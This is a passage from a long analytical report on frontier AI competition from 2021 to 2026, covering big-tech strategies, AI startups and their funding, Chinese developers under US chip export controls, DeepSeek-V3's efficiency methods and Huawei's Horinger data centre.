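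Some of the reasons leaders gave also depend more than others on having a leading model. Zuckerberg's fear of arriving too late makes sense only if being first matters a great deal, but a cloud company can recover the cost of its chips from whichever company is first. Azure's annual revenue had passed $100 billion by October 2026, and Microsoft had sold more than 30 million paid seats for its workplace Copilot, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy*.

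### Letting others lead

In 2026 the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon both said publicly that they could accept other companies leading at the frontier. Siegler noted both statements in August, and thought this was easier to say for companies that owned large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and were not at the frontier anyway. He also pointed out that Amazon's Jassy still promised to pursue a frontier model.

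Nadella went further in November, when he said at the *New York Times* DealBook summit that Microsoft's models were three to six months behind on purpose, because that made them much cheaper. Monitor's *Microsoft* reports that he found the delay acceptable as long as Microsoft could build its models with 5 to 20 per cent of the compute that the most capable models need.

Waiting alone would not save that much. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, frontier runs used 67 per cent of their present compute three months ago and 45 per cent six months ago. To reach 20 per cent or less, Microsoft would also need better methods, smaller models for narrower uses, or lessons from what the leaders had already tried. If Nadella's figures are right, following closely is far cheaper than leading, which would help explain why so many companies can afford it.

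Nadella's argument for following is that most customers do not need the best model. In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (2026), he writes that extra capability already brings little extra benefit for many well-defined business tasks. His example is a system for processing trade claims at Unilever, the consumer goods company. Its developers used a frontier model to build a test and collect data, then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well at a fraction of the cost. But the example also shows that followers depend on frontier models, since the developers needed one for the first step and Nadella recommends that other companies begin the same way.

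Microsoft's model-builders describe a more ambitious goal. In October Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power, according to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with a deliberate delay of three to six months, unless he was comparing it with an older OpenAI model or on a narrow set of tasks. In November *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced seven more models and a mission to build "the very best models in the world", but promoted the models mostly on price. One of them, MAI Code 2, reached 96 per cent of the coding performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5 per cent of the price, by Microsoft's own measurements.

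Of the four companies, only Google was clearly competing for the lead in December 2026. Meta had the money and wanted to compete, and it had no stake in a leading developer to fall back on, but it had not yet shown a model that matched the best. Microsoft and Amazon were chiefly suppliers and investors, and had given up, at least for the time being, on spending what it would take to be first. Both still counted as serious projects because they had research teams, enormous computing power and a declared intention to build frontier models.

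That is a sensible choice if the leaders stay close, because customers can switch between similar models and the companies that own the data centres and sell the office software keep their bargaining power. Nadella told an interviewer in October that AI was "not an industry where your initial success means anything". Neely (2026), in *The case for coming second (Semafor)*, accepts the logic but notes that it also suits Microsoft's interests, and that a follower can wait too long. If one laboratory pulled decisively ahead, companies that relied on other people's models would have to negotiate from a weak position. Microsoft's and Amazon's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would then give them a share of the winner's profits, but not control of its model.

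## Startups founded to compete at the frontier, 2021 to 2026

When Anthropic began in 2021, it had no data centre, product or income. Five years later, Amazon and Google both owned stakes in it, and neither had a clearly better model. New companies could compete with far richer ones because they could get most of what they lacked from others. Cloud companies rented out chips, and investors provided money up front. Few people had experience training very large models, but they could leave their employers. Startups also had little reputation to lose and no search business to protect, while concern for both had made Google hesitate.

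### Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. According to Fortune, they left partly because they thought OpenAI was emphasizing commercial products too much. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, became Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws, and Tom Brown had led the GPT-3 paper. They knew much of what the papers left out, such as which experiments had failed.

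Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By Cottier's estimate, that was about two and a half times what OpenAI had spent on all the compute for GPT-3. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Google then reportedly invested about $300 million. These investments gave Anthropic about $1 billion before it released a product. According to Dominguez in the newsletter The VC Corner, its 2022 presentation to investors relied on the team's reputation and a waiting list of 2,500 companies.

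Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to speed up an AI race. It released Claude in March 2023, about two years after the company was founded, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, which was stronger. A year later, Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic reported and overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models.

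It rented its computing power, mainly from Google and later also from Amazon. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its 2023 compute spending at $433 million.

### xAI

Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, registered xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July. His eleven co-founders came mostly from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Igor Babuschkin had worked on DeepMind's Gopher language model. At Microsoft, Greg Yang had helped develop a way to choose a large model's hyperparameters by experimenting on a much smaller one, which saves a newcomer many expensive trials.

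By December 2023 xAI had raised about $135 million of a planned $1 billion. It raised $6 billion in May 2024, at a valuation of $24 billion, and another $6 billion that December.

xAI's first model, Grok-1, appeared in November 2023. xAI measured its score on MMLU at 73.0 per cent, slightly above GPT-3.5's 70.0 but far below GPT-4's. The company had taken eight months to match the model behind the original ChatGPT. Grok 3 led Chatbot Arena when it came out in February 2025, so xAI caught up with the leading models in just under two years, about a year less than Anthropic had needed. But xAI started two years later than Anthropic, when better chips and more published research were available, and its founder was one of the richest people in the world.

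xAI also obtained computing power differently. In 2024 it turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre called Colossus. The company says it installed the first 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. It ran gas turbines on the site because a full connection to the electricity grid would have taken too long. Colossus became one of the largest AI clusters in the world before xAI was two years old.

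By mid-2026 xAI had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, despite its many chips and the record training run behind its Grok 4. SpaceXAI, as xAI was called after merging with Musk's rocket company, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. That month Grok 4.5 scored 1271 on a leaderboard for building web applications, where people compare the results without knowing which model made them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1333 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1260. If these ratings work like chess ratings, people would prefer Sonnet 5's application to Grok's about 59 per cent of the time. That gap is small, but the leaderboard covers only one kind of task.

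### The 2023 claim that nobody could catch up

In April 2023, TechCrunch described the documents Anthropic was using to raise up to $5 billion. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, a repost of the article, Anthropic told investors that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It also said it believed that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up in later cycles. This sales pitch gave investors a reason to invest immediately. It also resembles Bostrom's argument about frontrunners, although it concerns companies and markets, not control of the world.

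The size of Anthropic's planned model did not keep rivals out. Anthropic expected its next frontier model to need about 10²⁵ FLOP, on clusters with tens of thousands of chips. That was about 32 times GPT-3's compute and four times that of Google's PaLM, not several orders of magnitude more than the largest existing models, as the article claimed. Fifteen months after the article, Meta gave away the weights of Llama 3.1, which had taken more than three times as much compute as Anthropic planned to use.

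The financial part of the argument has held up better, since good models did bring in money that paid for better ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or the full $5 billion of the 2023 plan about every six and a half weeks. Its compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A newcomer with $124 million could no longer buy a comparable amount of compute.

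The leading models of late 2026 also came from companies that were already building large models in 2023. A draft Anthropic announcement that leaked in March 2026 described a new model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also predicted in the draft that a wave of other models with similar skills would follow, so it does not seem to have expected a permanent lead.

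Rivals continued to release competing models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). In October Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The Chinese company Z.ai built the open-weight model with a small fraction of Anthropic's money.

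The prediction looks too strong, but it is too early to reject it completely, because it was about the cycles that follow the best models of 2025 and 2026, and those have barely begun. The leaders could still pull away if AI systems come to do most AI research. Up to December 2026, however, they had to keep spending enormous sums to stay a few months ahead.

### Anthropic's accounts in autumn 2026

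Anthropic published detailed accounts because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The following results come from an amended filing with the American securities regulator, summarised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
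| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed. Excluding that charge and pay in shares, the company made an operating profit of 15 per cent of revenue, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter.

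To replace the expensive short-term compute, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Price reductions and discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be a reason, which would be hard to reconcile with a lead too large for anyone to close.

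Investors were still willing to fund Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) cites reports that the company hoped to raise about $100 billion more by selling shares, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

### Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI

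The companies that followed could raise in a first or second round what Anthropic had needed years to collect.

| Company | Founded | Some of the founders | Main early funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy, from OpenAI; Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple | $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation (2024); $2 billion at $32 billion (2025) |
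| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati, John Schulman and Barret Zoph, from OpenAI | $2 billion at $12 billion (2025) |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, from DeepMind | $130 million (by March 2025); $2 billion at $8 billion (October 2025) |

SSI has the most money and has shown the least. It planned to skip commercial products and build safe superintelligence directly. It published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), which also gives Sutskever's reasons for taking a different route. He calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks AI has since returned to an age of research. He expects larger models to keep improving but still generalise far worse than people. Anthropic and xAI had followed an approach described in published papers, but SSI is betting that the next large advance will come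 from a different one.

In July 2026 SSI announced that its research was now worth scaling and that a substantial investment by Nvidia would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites press reports that Nvidia's investment was $5 billion, on top of the roughly $7 billion SSI had already raised. Only 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn, so its $32 billion valuation came to nearly $1 billion for each of them. In August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported rumours of a first model, but SSI does not appear to have released one by December.

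Thinking Machines Lab began with Tinker, a service for adapting other developers' open-weight models, and released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives it 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each token, and 45 trillion tokens of training data. By the rule of six, training took about

6 × 41 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about as much compute as Anthropic had planned for its frontier model in 2023, and roughly one forty-fifth of the amount used for Grok 4. Under the same mid-range chip assumptions as before, the run would cost about $25 million, just over 1 per cent of the company's first funding round.

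Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed. It scored 1257 on the July leaderboard for web applications, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company presents it mainly as a good base for customers to adapt. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) calls this a different bet from that of laboratories competing to build the most capable model. The company may be preparing to compete more directly. In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a plan to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, with the first due in early 2027. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, a data centre of that size would cost far more than the company has raised.

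Thinking Machines Lab therefore sought more money. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the amount at $5 billion to $6 billion. An automatically generated DoNews item, *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, reported that in November the company was still seeking $5 billion and had announced a successor, Inkling 2 Small.

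Reflection AI's future was the least certain of the three. In 2025 it released its first product, Asimov, an assistant that answers questions about a company's software. Later that year it raised $2 billion to build open-weight frontier models in the United States, as an alternative to Chinese ones. Reflection had none of the eighteen models on the July leaderboard, though the leaderboard covers only one task. In October 2026 Nvidia, which already had an $800 million stake, was in early talks to buy the company, hire its staff or invest more, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*.

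As of late 2026, SSI and Reflection had not reached parity with the leaders, and Thinking Machines had done so on a few tasks at most. All three had plenty of money but little evidence that they could match the leaders, though with enough compute they could still fully qualify as serious projects.

### What investors bought

An investor in a company with no product is buying a share of a possible future. Suppose that a startup will either succeed or become worthless. The investment breaks even if the chance of success is

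price today ÷ (value if successful × fraction of the stake left after later rounds)

Thinking Machines raised money at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, when Anthropic's most recent valuation was $61.5 billion. If Thinking Machines could at best match Anthropic's valuation, and its investors kept their full share, it needed about a 20 per cent chance of doing so to justify the price they paid. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a chance of about 1.2 per cent would have been enough. If later rounds halved the investors' share, both required chances would double. Anthropic's rise therefore made it easier to justify investing in startups that were unlikely to succeed, at least for people who believed its success could be repeated.

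A team that can train large models has value to a bigger company even if its product fails, so the assumption that failure leaves nothing is also too harsh. Investors in Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had already found this. Constantin notes that by hiring Reflection's staff, Nvidia could obtain both people and technology without a lengthy review by regulators.

Nvidia has a further reason to invest. Startups spend much of their money on its chips, so part of its investment comes back as sales, and having more independent laboratories makes it less dependent on a few very large customers. According to 智东西, Nvidia looked closely at SSI's secret research before the deal, so it may have known things that outsiders did not. Its investment is therefore better evidence of technical progress than the valuation alone, but it is not strong evidence, because Nvidia benefits from chip sales even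 if the research disappoints.

### How staff carried methods from one laboratory to another

Almost all of these companies began when experienced people left an established laboratory, as did Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. California, where most of the American laboratories are, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join or start a competitor. The law still protects trade secrets, but it is hard to stop engineers from using their judgement about what works.

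That judgement can save a lot of money, because experienced staff can skip experiments they have already seen fail. Cottier's two hypothetical teams differed almost ninefold in cost, which gives a rough idea of what such people are worth. Laboratories clearly consider the knowledge valuable. In 2025, xAI sued both a former engineer and OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets.

Researchers' freedom to change employers also makes it hard for a startup to keep its advantage. Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025, and Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with several colleagues from Thinking Machines. By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left. Departing staff can bring what they learned at one laboratory to its competitors within months, even if it is never published.

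By 2026 startups could learn recent methods from competitors' published work as well as from former colleagues. Murati, who led Thinking Machines, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, but the design of the company's Inkling model drew on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, according to *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (箫雨, 2026). Inkling's post-training also began with examples generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka notes that most of the compute for post-training then went into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Thinking Machines still needed skilled people to do all this.

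## Chinese developers, 2021 to 2026

A California startup such as Thinking Machines could build on Chinese designs in 2026 because Chinese developers had spent five years catching up and had published much of what they learned. They had less money than their American competitors, and from October 2022 they could not legally buy the best American chips.

### From Wu Dao to the "hundred-model war"

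The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute supported by the city government and the science ministry, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but used only a small part of its network for each token, so the parameter count overstates the computation that went into it. Wu Dao never became a popular product and mattered more for the experience it gave the people who built it. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the work, also helped found Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, another contributor, founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

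Huawei, Baidu and others had trained models of about GPT-3's size by 2022, but ChatGPT still came as a shock. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, where the government had adopted a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier. Developers hurried to release their own models, and many started from Meta's open-weight Llama or its architecture. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and Alibaba followed in April. The brokerage CLSA counted at least 130 Chinese language models that summer, during what the Chinese press called the "hundred-model war".

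Few of these developers were serious, since adapting Llama costs far less than training a frontier model. By the end of 2024, attention had focused on six startups known as the "six tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Their founders told Caixin Global (2025) that Chinese models had nearly matched OpenAI's on some measures, but they had an interest in saying so because they were still raising money.

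### Who paid

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu paid for their models with profits from existing businesses such as short videos, shopping, games and search. Alibaba also used its profits to invest in five of the startups known as the six tigers, and in early 2024 it led a round of more than $1 billion for Moonshot. Private venture capital supplied much of the startups' remaining funding. *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (Liu and Han, 2025) put Zhipu's value at over 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), about a fifth of Thinking Machines' valuation six months later.

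DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them. High-Flyer had funded DeepSeek since it was founded in 2023, so the laboratory could do research for years without having to please outside investors or sell much. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is now preparing to sell shares in Shanghai at a valuation of $74 billion.

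Local governments also invested in AI developers. In March 2025 investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, and Shanghai's state funds backed StepFun. Some of these investors were also customers. 张 reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* that Zhipu worked with Hangzhou's city investment group on models for public transport, flood control and road maintenance.

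The state, however, funded chips more than language models. Its share of direct investment in Chinese AI was about 25 per cent in 2026, but 47 per cent for chips and servers, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarises research by the consultancy Rhodium Group. In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright expect this emphasis on chips to continue even if the state invests more aggressively.

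The stock market became a major source of funding in January 2026, when Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart, raising about $560 million and $620 million. Zhipu's proceeds would have covered a year and a half of research compute at its early 2025 rate of spending. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from listings and private rounds in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic raised more than twice that amount in a single round in May.

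### What the export controls restricted

In October 2022 the US government barred the sale to China of chips that combined very high computing speed with very fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which could calculate about as fast but exchanged data more slowly, so it could sell them there legally. A year later the government closed this gap by dropping the link-speed criterion and restricting chips based on computing performance alone.

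Nvidia next designed the H20, a much slower chip with plenty of memory, which suits it to inference better than to training. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and, as The Lowdown Blog (2025) records, approved sales that July. It later also opened the way for the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, and Rhodium Group reports shipments from August 2026. Some developers faced further limits. The United States put Zhipu on its "entity list" in 2025, which restricts the company's access to American technology, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*

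Chinese firms adapted by buying the weaker legal chips while they could, obtaining others through third countries, and renting access to chips through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that the rules don't cap remote use of advanced American chips, and that nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much Chinese firms rent. Any estimate of China's computing power based on chips inside the country may therefore be too low.

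Switching to domestic chips was harder. Epoch AI described their software as buggy and poorly documented, and expected developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they could get them. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that Chinese laboratories still relied on Nvidia in mid-2026 while exploring alternatives. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

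The remaining adaptation was to get more out of each chip, and DeepSeek described how it did so in unusual detail.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computing power

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips. It scored 88.5 per cent on MMLU and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading American models of their type, though it was slightly worse than Claude at software engineering and answered fewer factual questions correctly in English.

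Most of the saving came from a "mixture of experts". Many of the model's layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only eight of them, plus one that every token uses. The model therefore uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. By the rule of six, its pretraining took

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a tenth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1, a dense model that DeepSeek-V3 outperformed.

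A router tends to favour a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

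DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a small range, so one unusually large value can cause many small ones to be rounded to zero. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time. In trials on two smaller models, using 8-bit numbers this way changed the loss by less than 0.25 per cent.

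The H800's slow links were a separate problem. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between them, and DeepSeek found that its chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. Its engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds data through the cluster from both ends so that the chips can process one batch while another is in transit. They also limited each token to four servers. These methods are the clearest case of engineering around the export rules, although they also save time on unrestricted chips.

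During training, the model also predicts more than one future token at each position, which gives it more to learn from the same text. When it writes an answer, it stores a compressed record of the earlier tokens. This takes much less memory, so inference is cheaper.

Few of these ideas were completely new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixtures of experts in language models to Google's GShard in 2020 and notes that the French company Mistral used one in January 2024. DeepSeek had tested its own version, and the compressed memory, in its previous model. Its achievement was to make all of these ideas work together at a large scale without having to repeat any failed stretch of training.

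### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's account of the training cost assumes that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The pretraining hours are believable. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by them gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, or 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak. This is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for well-run training, though the percentage is only half as high when measured against the chip's 8-bit peak.

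But the figure covers only one successful training run. The technical report states that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". In ablation experiments, developers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. The figure also excludes salaries and the upfront cost of a cluster, since a rental price spreads that cost over many years of use. Post-training looks almost free partly because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason with examples from an R1-series model that it had already paid to develop.

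Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full cost of developing V3. If the final run took the same share of V3's total compute as final runs did at MiniMax (23 per cent) or Z.ai (12 per cent), the total was about $24 million to $46 million. This estimate is rough, because those shares cover all of a company's models over many months, but it is more comparable to an American laboratory's budget than the cost of the final run alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was roughly what one should expect from the steady fall in costs. Amodei was also arguing for tighter export controls, but his figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is first-hand.

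### R1 and the reaction in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. It trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and kept its method secret. DeepSeek published its method and the model's weights, and charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price.

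A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, a loss of about $590 billion in value and then a record for a single company. Many investors had reasoned that if $5.6 million could buy a frontier model, the world would need far fewer chips. They were comparing the price of one training run with the price of whole data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the largest buyers of chips, did not share their conclusion, and all four spent more in 2025 than in the year before.

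R1 had a more lasting effect on other developers by showing them how to build reasoning models, much as the scaling papers had done for pretraining. In China it also made releasing open weights normal. Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, that July. Baidu also opened some of its models, although its chief executive had long defended closed ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that openness suits a manufacturing country, because cheap open models spread through factories and logistics, which then generate useful data. A simpler and more convincing explanation of why firms chose openness is that a developer few foreign customers know or trust gains users quickly by giving its model away.

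### What became of the six tigers

R1 was bad news for companies that had raised large sums to build similar models. The Information wrote at the time that the six startups faced "a real test for survival".

Two of them stopped pretraining large models. 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, stopped training very large models around the beginning of 2025. Part of its team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and the company began building business software on other developers' models, including DeepSeek's. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine that year. StepFun continued to train large models but concentrated on images, sound and software for phones and cars.

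Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot stayed in the competition, though at the end of 2025 it was not obvious that they would. Caixin Global (2025) reported at the time that the contest was mainly between the internet giants, led by Alibaba and ByteDance, and that the cost had pushed most startups back to work for particular industries. The Hong Kong listings came weeks later. By August 2026, Moonshot's valuation had risen from about $4 billion to $50 billion.

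New companies were still entering. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares three of them, the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build language models from scratch. The field had shrunk from a hundred models in 2023 to perhaps a dozen serious or nearly serious developers, but the number of developers was no longer clearly falling.

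### Many users, little revenue

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese firms earned about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The table shows the annual rate of revenue in mid-2026 and, where available, Rhodium Group's estimates of valuation and gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers).

| Developer | Annualised AI revenue ($ billion) | Valuation divided by revenue | Gross margin |
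|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 21 | 65% |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34 | – |
| ByteDance | 4 | – | – |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | – | – |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot | 1 | 50 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 to 1 | 163 | 45% |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | – | 18% |

Estimates of DeepSeek's revenue range from $500 million (China Money Network) to about $1 billion (张, summarising Epoch AI). The valuation multiple of 163 is based on the lower figure. The revenue figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover access to models through their clouds, so they leave out what AI adds to the companies' advertising and shopping revenue.

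Revenue is low despite the large number of users because few Chinese consumers pay, and those who do pay little. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users. About 6 per cent of MiniMax's 27.6 million monthly users were paying customers in 2025, and its consumer apps had a gross margin of 4.7 per cent.

Open weights also let other companies undercut the developer. Z.ai published GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and offered it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models and suppliers. Twelve other companies were selling the model there within a day, and 26 within three weeks, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. The model's use grew by 17 per cent over that time, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88 per cent to 22. Only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. Moonshot has tried to avoid this through the licence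 for its Kimi K3, which requires any model-hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate commercial agreement.

Low revenue matters because frontier training costs more each year. The big platforms can subsidise their models, but even they are under strain. The combined free cash flow (cash left after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American cloud companies facing the same problem have borrowed heavily through bonds, which Chinese AI firms have hardly begun to do. Rhodium Group concludes that further expansion in China probably depends on stock market sentiment.

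### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides rare evidence of China's computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the site's buildings in satellite photographs. They used the count to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the chips could draw. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

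Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site had computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s in November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI examined were likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about fourteen times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still be a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity.

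The Horinger site is easily big enough for a developer to enter frontier AI. At a quarter of its peak speed, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about two days. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy the entire site for more than nine months.

Chinese developers are held back more by a shortage of chips than of electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. A major bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent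 of Nvidia's.

### Full rival or close follower

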